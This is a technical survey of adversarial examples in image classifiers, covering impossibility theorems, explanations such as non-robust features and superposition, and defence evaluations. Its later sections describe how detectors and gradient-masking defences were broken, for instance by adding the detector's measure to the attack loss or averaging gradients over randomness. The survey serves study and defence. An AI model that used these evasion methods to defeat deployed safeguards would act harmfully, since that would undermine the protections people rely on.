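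Many familiar spaces meet the condition, including any with independent features where the size of an attack is measured by the number of features changed. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) calculated how large an attack must be when inputs are made of random bits. With 10,000 bits and a 1% error rate, flipping about 117 bits is enough to turn half of all inputs into errors, and flipping about 234 is enough for 99%. The theorem does not apply directly to a spam filter that checks which words appear in an email, because although those features are also yes-or-no, words in real emails are far from independent.

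Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, came closer to images by letting each of the n pixel values range from 0 to 1, so that every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. They make two assumptions about a class c. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to c, and the probability density of the class never exceeds some number U, where U = 1 would mean that its images are spread evenly over the whole cube. Then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

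$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) corrects a misprint in the exponent of the original theorem. If two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, then U = 2, and a distance of 1 is enough for at least 98.6% of images. For an image of CIFAR-10 size, a change of that length is about 4.6/255 per pixel value.

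Distance here means the straight-line length of the change. The theorem is much weaker for the limit most experiments use, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. For the same two classes and a cap of 8/255, it guarantees adversarial examples for only about one image in sixteen. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets nearly match this bound, so a better proof could not strengthen it much.

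*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* assumes that a generator turns a random vector of d normally distributed values into an image, and that moving the vector by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L. If the classifier puts no more than half of all images in any one class, at least 83% of images lie within 2L of an image that it labels differently. Whether 2L is small depends on d. If L is 1 and a typical image has length √d, a change of 2L is a fifth of the image's length when d is 100 and a fiftieth when d is 10,000.

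### Changed answers and wrong answers

These theorems do not all count the same thing as an adversarial example. Diochnos and colleagues compared the definitions in use and showed that they can lead to very different bounds. Two matter most here, one based on a change of prediction and the other on a region of error:

| | Change of prediction | Region of error |
|---|---|---|
| The altered input x′ counts if | f(x′) differs from f(x) | f(x′) differs from the true class of x′ |
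| A perfect classifier | Can be vulnerable | Is never vulnerable |
| A classifier that always gives the same answer | Is never vulnerable | Is vulnerable wherever its errors are close |

Suppose that inputs are normally distributed as before and that an input's true class is the sign of its first value. A classifier that checks this sign is perfect. Half of all inputs have a first value between −0.67 and 0.67, so changing that value by at most 0.67 flips the classifier's answer on them. All these inputs have adversarial examples by the first definition. But the change also flips the true class, so the classifier is right both before and after it. The classifier has no adversarial examples by the second definition, because it never makes an error.

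*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* defines adversarial examples by the change of prediction. Shafahi and colleagues count any answer other than the true class of the original image, which is equivalent when the classifier labels the original correctly. These theorems therefore cover perfect classifiers. They require a limit on how much of the space one class can occupy, rather than an error rate. Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues use the region of error, so their theorems require the classifier to make some mistakes. These definitions are easy to confuse. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for instance, describe the result on concentric spheres as covering even an optimal classifier. But a classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors on the spheres, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

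For a photograph with an invisible change, the definitions agree, because the true class stays the same. But the change-of-prediction theorems hold for any way of dividing images into classes, including the true one. If their assumptions held for photographs and invisible changes, most photographs of dogs would be an invisible change away from a photograph that really shows something else, which nobody believes. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* concludes that if people really do withstand small changes, no smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs can describe natural images.

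A similar objection applies to region-of-error theorems when all the data form one concentrated space. In the normal example, any class that contains 10% of inputs lies within 1.28 of half of all inputs, which is closer than the errors are. The objection doesn't apply to the concentric spheres, because points are concentrated within each class and a gap of 0.3 separates the classes. Of the cases these theorems cover, this one seems the most relevant to photographs, where the true classes are clearly separate but a classifier might still have errors close to every input.

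### Errors in random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the Gaussian inequality to real images. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, but adding normally distributed noise to one photograph produces copies whose distribution is known exactly.

For a linear classifier, the share μ of noisy copies that it gets wrong fixes the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

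$$\text{distance} = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value. If σ is 0.1 and the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a CIFAR-10 image the noise itself has a typical length of 5.54, so the adversarial example is more than 20 times closer to the original than the noisy copies are. Someone who sees a 1% error rate under heavy noise might think the classifier quite sturdy, but that rate already implies an error very close by.

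Deep networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for them. For each image, they measured the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The typical length of the noise was 31.4, but the formula predicts a "poodle" at a distance of only 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. The match is only rough, since an attack that accepted any wrong label found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

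They also prove that for any classifier, linear or not, the median distance from a *noisy* copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The theorem assumes nothing about the photographs, but it applies only to noisy ones. For clean photographs, the link between the error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error is an experimental finding. It suggests that adversarial examples and ordinary failures on grainy pictures are largely the same problem, and that a defence that doesn't change the error rate in noise has probably not moved the errors further away. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the linear prediction, with errors further away than the formula implies.

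### Whether real images fit the assumptions

Gilmer and colleagues themselves provided some of the first evidence against a purely geometric explanation. They constructed an error region for MNIST that contains 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the rest. No theorem based only on the error rate and the shape of the data can therefore prove that the errors must be closer than that. An ordinary network they trained had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average.

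The generator theorem leaves a similar gap between the limit it sets on robustness and the robustness of tested networks. For CIFAR-10, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* estimates that a change of at most 10% of an image's length is enough to alter any classifier's answer on a quarter of images. In the paper's tests, a change of about 0.02% was enough for ordinary networks, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one.

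In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general method for such measurements. It searches a collection of images for the region where a classifier's errors would do the least harm, which is one that contains a required share of the images and has as few others as possible within the budget. Each region found gives an estimate of how much vulnerability concentration could force, and a better search can only lower that estimate. The first searches used regions built from boxes. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) instead used regions with flat boundaries, the best possible shape for normally distributed data. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this lowered the estimate of the least possible adversarial risk (the share of images with an error within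 the budget) from 18.1% to 6.3%.

Trained networks do far worse than 6.3%. At the same budget, the undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues attacked was vulnerable on every image, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues was vulnerable on at least 54% of images. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the main cause of image classifiers' vulnerability, at least on the collections they measured.

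That conclusion is limited because the search can place the errors anywhere, including where no sensible classifier would make them. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two normally distributed clusters, one for each class. The least harmful errors lie on the far side of a cluster, away from the other class. A classifier with those errors would fail on the easiest inputs and get all the borderline ones right, whereas real classifiers tend to fail on images that people also find ambiguous.

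Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using labels from many people for each test image, and required the error region to contain images that people disagree about. This requirement made the limits on robustness much lower. A classifier that makes human-like mistakes thus probably cannot close all of the gap that Prescott and colleagues found, but this is because some images are hard to label, not because high-dimensional space forces every error to be close.

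Shafahi and colleagues' theorem has a different problem. It needs U to be modest, but U is huge if a class occupies only a tiny part of the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that part's volume for photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures. They enclosed all the images in each class in a box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the average box filled about e^(−0.80 × 3072), or 10^−1067, of the cube. The share was even smaller at higher resolutions.

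With a class that small, the theorem guarantees nothing unless a typical pixel value changes by about half of the brightness range. Actual attacks on the same kinds of image typically need a change of 1% or less. For the theorem to apply to changes of that size, a class would have to fill at least a tenth of the cube. The volumes are rough estimates, because the researchers had to create flipped, rotated and cropped copies to get enough images for the calculation. But no plausible correction would close a gap of a thousand orders of magnitude.

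In the same study, however, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks at four resolutions and found that attacks get easier as images get larger. On the seed photographs, fooling an adversarially trained EfficientNet on 90% of images required a typical change of about 6.6/255 per pixel value at 64 by 64 pixels, but only 1.2/255 at 400 by 400. They leave open whether this comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

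Shafahi and colleagues argue that extra pixels do not in themselves make images harder to classify robustly. They consider enlarging each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels. They prove that the change needed to fool every possible classifier then grows by a factor of b, as does the length of the image, so the enlarged digits are no harder to classify robustly than the originals. Ordinary training still produced much more vulnerable classifiers on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training. Variety within a class does seem to matter. Enlarged digits of 56 by 56 pixels have about as many values as CIFAR-10 photographs, but classifiers of the photographs were far easier to fool, even after adversarial training.

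Shafahi and colleagues call the question of inevitability "ill-posed" because the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the way of measuring changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples. The measurements support that conclusion for small images, but they can't rule out that geometry matters more for large and varied ones, where nobody has enough data to measure concentration well.

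### When a robust classifier can exist

A robust classifier may be possible if classes occupy tiny parts of the space. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal and colleagues (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They call such a class "concentrated", which is confusing because it is close to the opposite of what concentration of measure requires. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say "localized" instead.

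The reason is that almost all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies near its surface. Suppose that all inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, and that a classifier must withstand any change of length up to 0.1. An input is safe only if the classifier assigns everything within 0.1 of it to the same class. Even if one class filled the ball, its safe inputs would have to fit in a ball of radius 0.9. In two dimensions, the smaller disc has 81% of the area. In 3,072 dimensions, the smaller ball has only 0.9^3072 of the volume, or about 10^−141. Almost all of the space is therefore unsafe, so a classifier can be robust only if almost no real inputs fall there.

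Photographs plausibly meet this condition, since nearly every point in the cube is meaningless static. The volumes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured also suggest this. But small regions aren't enough, because they can still lie side by side. Pal and colleagues add the requirement that the regions for different classes be well separated, and prove that a robust classifier exists when both requirements are met. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard separation as generally intractable to check for real images. The best evidence for separation is that people rarely mistake one object for another after a tiny change to a picture. This suggests that a robust way of sorting photographs exists, but doesn't show how to compute it.

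### Learning a robust classifier and finding an error

Training may not find a robust classifier even when one exists. The concentric spheres are a clear example because the perfect classifier for them is so simple. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between points, but notes that standard networks are extremely difficult to train to be robust on them in high dimensions.

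Gilmer and colleagues saw something similar in a small network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. The network makes no errors if each of its 500 coefficients lies within a certain range. When they trained it on 50 million points, with a new sample at every step, every coefficient ended up in that range. When they trained it on a fixed set of one million points, most of the coefficients ended up outside the range, but the network still made no errors on 20 million random test points. On typical inputs, the effects of coefficients above the range and those below it cancelled out, and only an attacker would pick an input on which they did not.

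They then started the network from a perfect solution and continued to train it. Within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again. Training lowers the average loss, which kept falling while the worst case got worse. So training that produces a robust classifier may not keep it robust unless the objective accounts for the worst case, as it does in adversarial training.

*Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) presents a method for converting an accurate classifier into one with proven robustness. On the concentric spheres, however, the changes that the new classifier is guaranteed to withstand are smaller than those the best possible classifier could withstand.

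The impossibility theorems don't show that an attacker can find the nearby errors. Shafahi and colleagues note that finding one might take too much computation to be practical. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules out this escape for some data. It proves that when an input's features are independent and the error rate isn't negligible, an attacker can find a nearby error in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. For neural networks in general, finding the *nearest* error is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always succeeds. But an attacker only needs an error within the allowed distance of the input, and on undefended image networks she can usually find one by taking a few steps along the gradient.

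## Experiments on why trained classifiers are so easy to fool

High-dimensional geometry seems to explain only a small part of why ordinary networks are so easy to fool on CIFAR-10. Since 2019, several groups have tried to explain the rest.

### Signals too faint to see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on useful information in the photographs. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the class, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that an attacker can reverse them with an invisible change.

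They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

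A non-robust feature helps a classifier predict the correct label on ordinary images, but a small, deliberate change to the image can make it misleading. Suppose a faint texture has an average strength of 0.01 in photographs of dogs and −0.01 in photographs of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each. A classifier that checks only whether the strength is positive or negative is right 97.7% of the time. But lowering the strength by 0.02 would give a typical dog photograph the texture of a typical cat photograph.

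Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two normally distributed classes, a classifier is vulnerable because a change can be small by the attacker's measure but large compared with the natural variation in the data. In the same model, adversarial training acts like adding noise in every direction, which makes the classifier rely less on faint signals.

### Training on labels that look wrong

To test the idea on real photographs, they built a training set in which only the invisible changes matched the labels:

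1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule (for example, every dog becomes a frog).
3. Alter the image slightly until the network assigns it to the new class. The change has a length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value.
4. Save the altered image with the new class as its label. To a person, it looks like a mislabelled photograph.
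5. Train a second network on these images alone, then test it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

They did the same with a cut-down version of ImageNet. The second network's accuracy on ordinary photographs was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
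| Altered images, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like from images labelled "frog" would call real dogs frogs and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a great deal from the invisible changes, and what it learned also applies to unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues infer that ordinary networks use non-robust features that occur naturally in photographs, and that attacks work by reversing them.

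They also tried removing the fragile signals. For each training photograph, they took a second photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. The adjusted image keeps the signals that this network uses, while its other signals have no connection with the training photograph's label. Ordinary training on these images, without any attacks, produced a network that classified many test photographs correctly even under attack, so ordinary training doesn't produce a fragile network on every dataset. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

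The proposal would also explain why attacks transfer, since networks that learn from similar photographs should pick up similar faint signals. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results and published their comments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the commenters were sceptical at first but reproduced the experiment with their own code. The dispute is therefore about what the result means.

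The altered images might have contained faint traces of ordinary, robust signals. For example, an attack that pushes a dog towards "frog" might make the picture slightly greener. To test this, Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only ten features that provably withstand small changes. With random labels it scored 23.5% on ordinary photographs, so robust signals explain part of the 63.3%. With fixed-rule labels it scored 6.81%, worse than guessing, and Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly explain most of that result.

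Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the invisible changes may not be needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, then collected the 18,768 training images it got wrong and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered images scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace argues that the labels carry information about the network that produced them, so the second network partly copies the first.

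In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), the same six researchers who ran the original experiment, reply that they were claiming exactly that useful features are copied from one network to another. If the attacks had changed only useless features, there would have been nothing useful to copy. This seems right, but Wallace's result does show that a good score after training on wrong labels isn't enough to identify which signals the network learned.

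The most damaging objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He designed an attack that pushes one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten others towards the true class. It fooled the target network on 98.6% of images, but those images made a newly trained network give the same wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary projected gradient descent. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with these images, the second network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. Almost every image therefore has an adversarial example that exploits a quirk of one network and doesn't help other networks learn to classify ordinary photographs.

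Nakkiran also produced a case where the data contain no fragile signals. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and one label in ten flipped. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with flipped labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

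Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing faults in networks will therefore not be enough. They add that the non-transferable attacks support their account of transfer, since images that fool only one network are also useless for training others.

It remains unclear how much each source contributes to the fragility. When Nakkiran repeated the original experiment with ordinary attacks and a budget of 8/255, the second network gave the true class for 23.7% of ordinary photographs and the fixed rule's wrong class for 40.4%, so it had learned more from the visible content than from the invisible changes. When the limit was on the overall length of the change, the network gave the true class for 33.2% and the wrong class for 27.3%.

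*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that the fragile signals are small patterns that normally occur as part of larger, visible ones. If so, robust networks should make better substitute models in transfer attacks, and the paper reports that they do. Fenaux and colleagues' much larger comparison found that robust networks made worse substitutes for attacking ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, possibly because the networks it used were more robust than those in the 2021 paper.

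### The dimension of class regions

Photographs are a tiny fraction of the images that a network can classify. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues studied the rest. They define a network's region for a class c as all the images that it assigns to c with high confidence:

$$\{\,x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\,\},$$

where D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. To sample this region, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises p(c | x), keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. Each new noise image gives another sample.

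They then measure how many dimensions the samples spread over. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others have a participation ratio of 10. A second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It needs an impractical number of samples in high dimensions, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

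For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one class, it was about 10. The second method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. The gap was even wider for the larger images in ImageNet, where an ordinary network had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

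Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Its regions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a caption of random letters each had over 135,000 dimensions, and samples from both look like noise.

### Why more dimensions can mean less distance

A random point in a room is usually far from a given wire, closer to a large sheet of cardboard, and closer still to a cloud of smoke that fills most of the room. Salvatore and colleagues work this out for an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

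$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\; \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The point and the ellipsoid's centre are both random, and the squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so each such direction adds 1/6. The second term covers the case where the ellipsoid extends in the right directions but not far enough. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid with few dimensions to about 50 for one with all of them.

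This toy model is the only place where Salvatore and colleagues show that more dimensions cause shorter distances, and even its shortest distances are too long for a real attack. The standard limit on an attack is a change of 8/255 in every pixel value, which has a squared length of about 3. After taking square roots, a squared distance of 50 is about four times as far as that limit allows. The radius matters as much as the dimension. A tiny ball in one corner of the cube extends in all 3,072 directions but is still far from nearly every point in the cube.

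### The test across 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have class regions with fewer dimensions, and those regions should be further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested these predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and both held. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks. The squared distance from random noise to a class region rose from almost zero for the most fragile networks to about 600 for those whose regions had the fewest dimensions. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern.

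These are correlations, because nobody has yet reduced the dimension directly to see whether robustness follows. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise the robustness separately. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though its class regions had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can be fairly robust and still have a very large number of dimensions.

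The two measurements also aren't independent. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. On a fragile network it stops almost at once, so the sample is still nearly pure noise, which varies equally in all 3,072 directions. Samples from ordinary networks fit this reading, with a variance of about 0.1 in most directions, close to the 1/12 (0.083) of uniform noise. The estimated dimension of 3,060 may therefore mean little more than that the class region is very close to random noise, which is what the dimension was supposed to explain.

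Samples from the most robust networks look more like their classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the searches for "horse", "dog" and "deer" began with noise and ended with recognizable animals. The regions for those three classes had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, among the lowest in the study.

If every class region comes close to every image, forcing a classifier to give one particular wrong answer should take only a slightly larger change to the image than forcing any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the extra change needed is modest and shrinks as image resolution rises, which indirectly supports the idea that the regions are this close.

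### Too many features in too few dimensions

Other recent experiments study superposition, in which a layer of the network represents more features than it has units. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if only a few are active at a time. But the features' directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one feature also activates others. This interference is usually small, but an attacker can make many small contributions add up.

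Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, makes networks easier to fool. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature appeared more rarely, the network packed in more features and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features were represented in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing. So, at least in these toy networks, packing and vulnerability each affect the other.

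For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a full-size network. They had to measure superposition indirectly, by training a second model to rebuild the network's internal activity from a small number of features. The second model was more accurate for robust networks, which suggests that their features overlap less. Images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features in the final stage as clean images did.

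In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used an artificial task in which they could compute the true class of any altered input. When the network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions than classes, attacks succeeded, and the direction of the changes closely matched the direction predicted from interference between features. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. Strong correlations forced almost the same arrangement on every network, and 98% transferred.

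Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers on CIFAR-10. When they squeezed the ten classes through two dimensions, interference between the classes predicted the pattern of each attack well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16, and some attacks still succeeded. Crowding just before the final layer can't explain most of what happens with ten dimensions, although earlier layers may be crowded. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that other causes exist.

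Stevinson and colleagues find that a network is more fragile when an internal layer has fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues count the dimensions of a set of images instead, so the two findings need not conflict. A network could have many internal dimensions and still accept only a narrow range of images as dogs.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. At all four settings he tried, adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those settings. He argues that adversarial training discards fragile features, leaving fewer to pack into the network. But the experiment's design nearly guarantees this result, because the attack budget is about 1 and no weak feature ever exceeds 0.2,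 so an attacker could always overwhelm the weak features.

### What each explanation recommends

| Main cause | Remedy it predicts | Evidence for the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile signals | Remove them from the training data, or train the network not to use them | Ordinary training on filtered photographs gave a fairly robust network |
| Overfitting and other faults | Cleaner labels, or stopping training earlier | Worked on black and white squares |
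| Class regions with too many dimensions | Train networks to have regions with fewer dimensions | A correlation across 18 networks |
| Superposition | More internal dimensions, or fewer features | Worked in toy networks |

Gorton and Lewis point out that their remedy would have a drawback, because superposition lets a network do the work of a much larger one. If fragile signals are the cause, giving them up reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. Overfitting, by contrast, has no benefit, so fixing it should have no drawback.

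Several of these causes probably operate together. Nakkiran's squares and Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task show that a network can be fragile even when a robust solution exists and the data contain nothing misleading, apart from some wrong labels in the squares. The filtered photographs show that changing the data alone can make a network much more robust. Salvatore and colleagues object that fragile signals can't fully explain the vulnerability, because robust networks don't merely ignore a few features; their entire class regions shrink. The objection is weak, since a network that stops responding to thousands of faint patterns would also stop confidently assigning noise to classes.

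Of the four remedies, filtering the data has the most direct evidence on real photographs. But Ilyas and colleagues needed a robust network to do the filtering, which they got by adversarial training.

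## How far defences have reduced the success of attacks

Adversarial training is one of the few defences that have held up against careful attack. Researchers proposed dozens of others between 2016 and 2020, often reporting high accuracy on adversarial examples. Most of those accuracy figures fell sharply once somebody designed an attack for the particular defence.

### Defences that hid the gradient

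In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to beat it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used adaptive attacks to beat all ten detectors they tested. A detector looks for some property that attacked images have and ordinary images lack. An attacker who knows what the detector measures can add that measurement to the loss she minimises, so that the search favours images that both get a wrong label and pass the detector. Many of the detectors also missed attacks by someone who didn't know a detector was in use.

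A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference. Each defence's designers claimed it was robust against white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, as defensive distillation had.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The rounded value stays constant except where it jumps from one tenth to the next, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction in which to change the pixels. But over changes larger than a tenth, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original. The attacker can therefore keep the rounding when she runs the image through the classifier and ignore it when she computes the gradient. Her gradients are slightly wrong, so she needs more iterations,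 but she still finds adversarial examples.

Other defences changed each image at random, so any single gradient was misleading. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A few defences passed the image through a network repeatedly, until the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. The team attacked these by searching only among images that the repeated processing would leave unchanged.

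"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports attacks that reduced six of seven defences to between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without any adversarial training their designers had added. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55%. The paper also tested two forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of about 8/255, and a variant kept 15% with half that budget.

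Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradient. One is that a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack. Others are that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, or that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. It is also a sign if an attack with no limit on the size of the change ever fails, because the attacker could replace the whole picture and so should succeed every time.

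Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and beat every one. They chose the thirteen to cover a range of ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general, but they reported every defence they chose.

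One of these defences keeps only the few largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's scores then jump when the image changes even slightly, so a gradient is accurate only over a tiny distance. Its designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of each image, and their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives far higher robust accuracy, so adding the defence made the network weaker.

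Another defence adds noise to an image and checks whether the class scores change more than usual. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until its scores, even with noise added, matched those of a real image from a different class. The attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught none of the altered images, though it would have flagged some ordinary photographs by mistake.

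A third defence relied so heavily on randomness that it had a 5% to 10% chance of mislabelling an unaltered image on each try. An attacker could therefore submit the same image until the classifier got it wrong.

None of these attacks needed new techniques. The defences' designers had often reused adaptive attacks that others had built for earlier defences. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which is a reason for caution about scores based only on a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

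Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean up each input before it reaches the classifier. Talluri reports in a review that this defence's robustness also collapsed in 2025, when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Talluri also reports that adaptive attacks have beaten safeguards on language models.

### Adversarial training as a contest

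Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

In practice, the trainer alternates between maximising the loss, as an attacker would, and minimising it. She attacks a small batch of images with projected gradient descent, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, and moves on to the next batch. She has to compute new attacks each time because the old ones were computed for the network before its parameters changed.

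Adversarial training uses an attack to search for the worst-case perturbation, but the attack finds it only approximately. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that training therefore minimises a loss smaller than the true worst case, and that the method comes with no guarantee. Its success also depends on the strength of the attack used in training. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences trained against a weak attack did not resist stronger ones.

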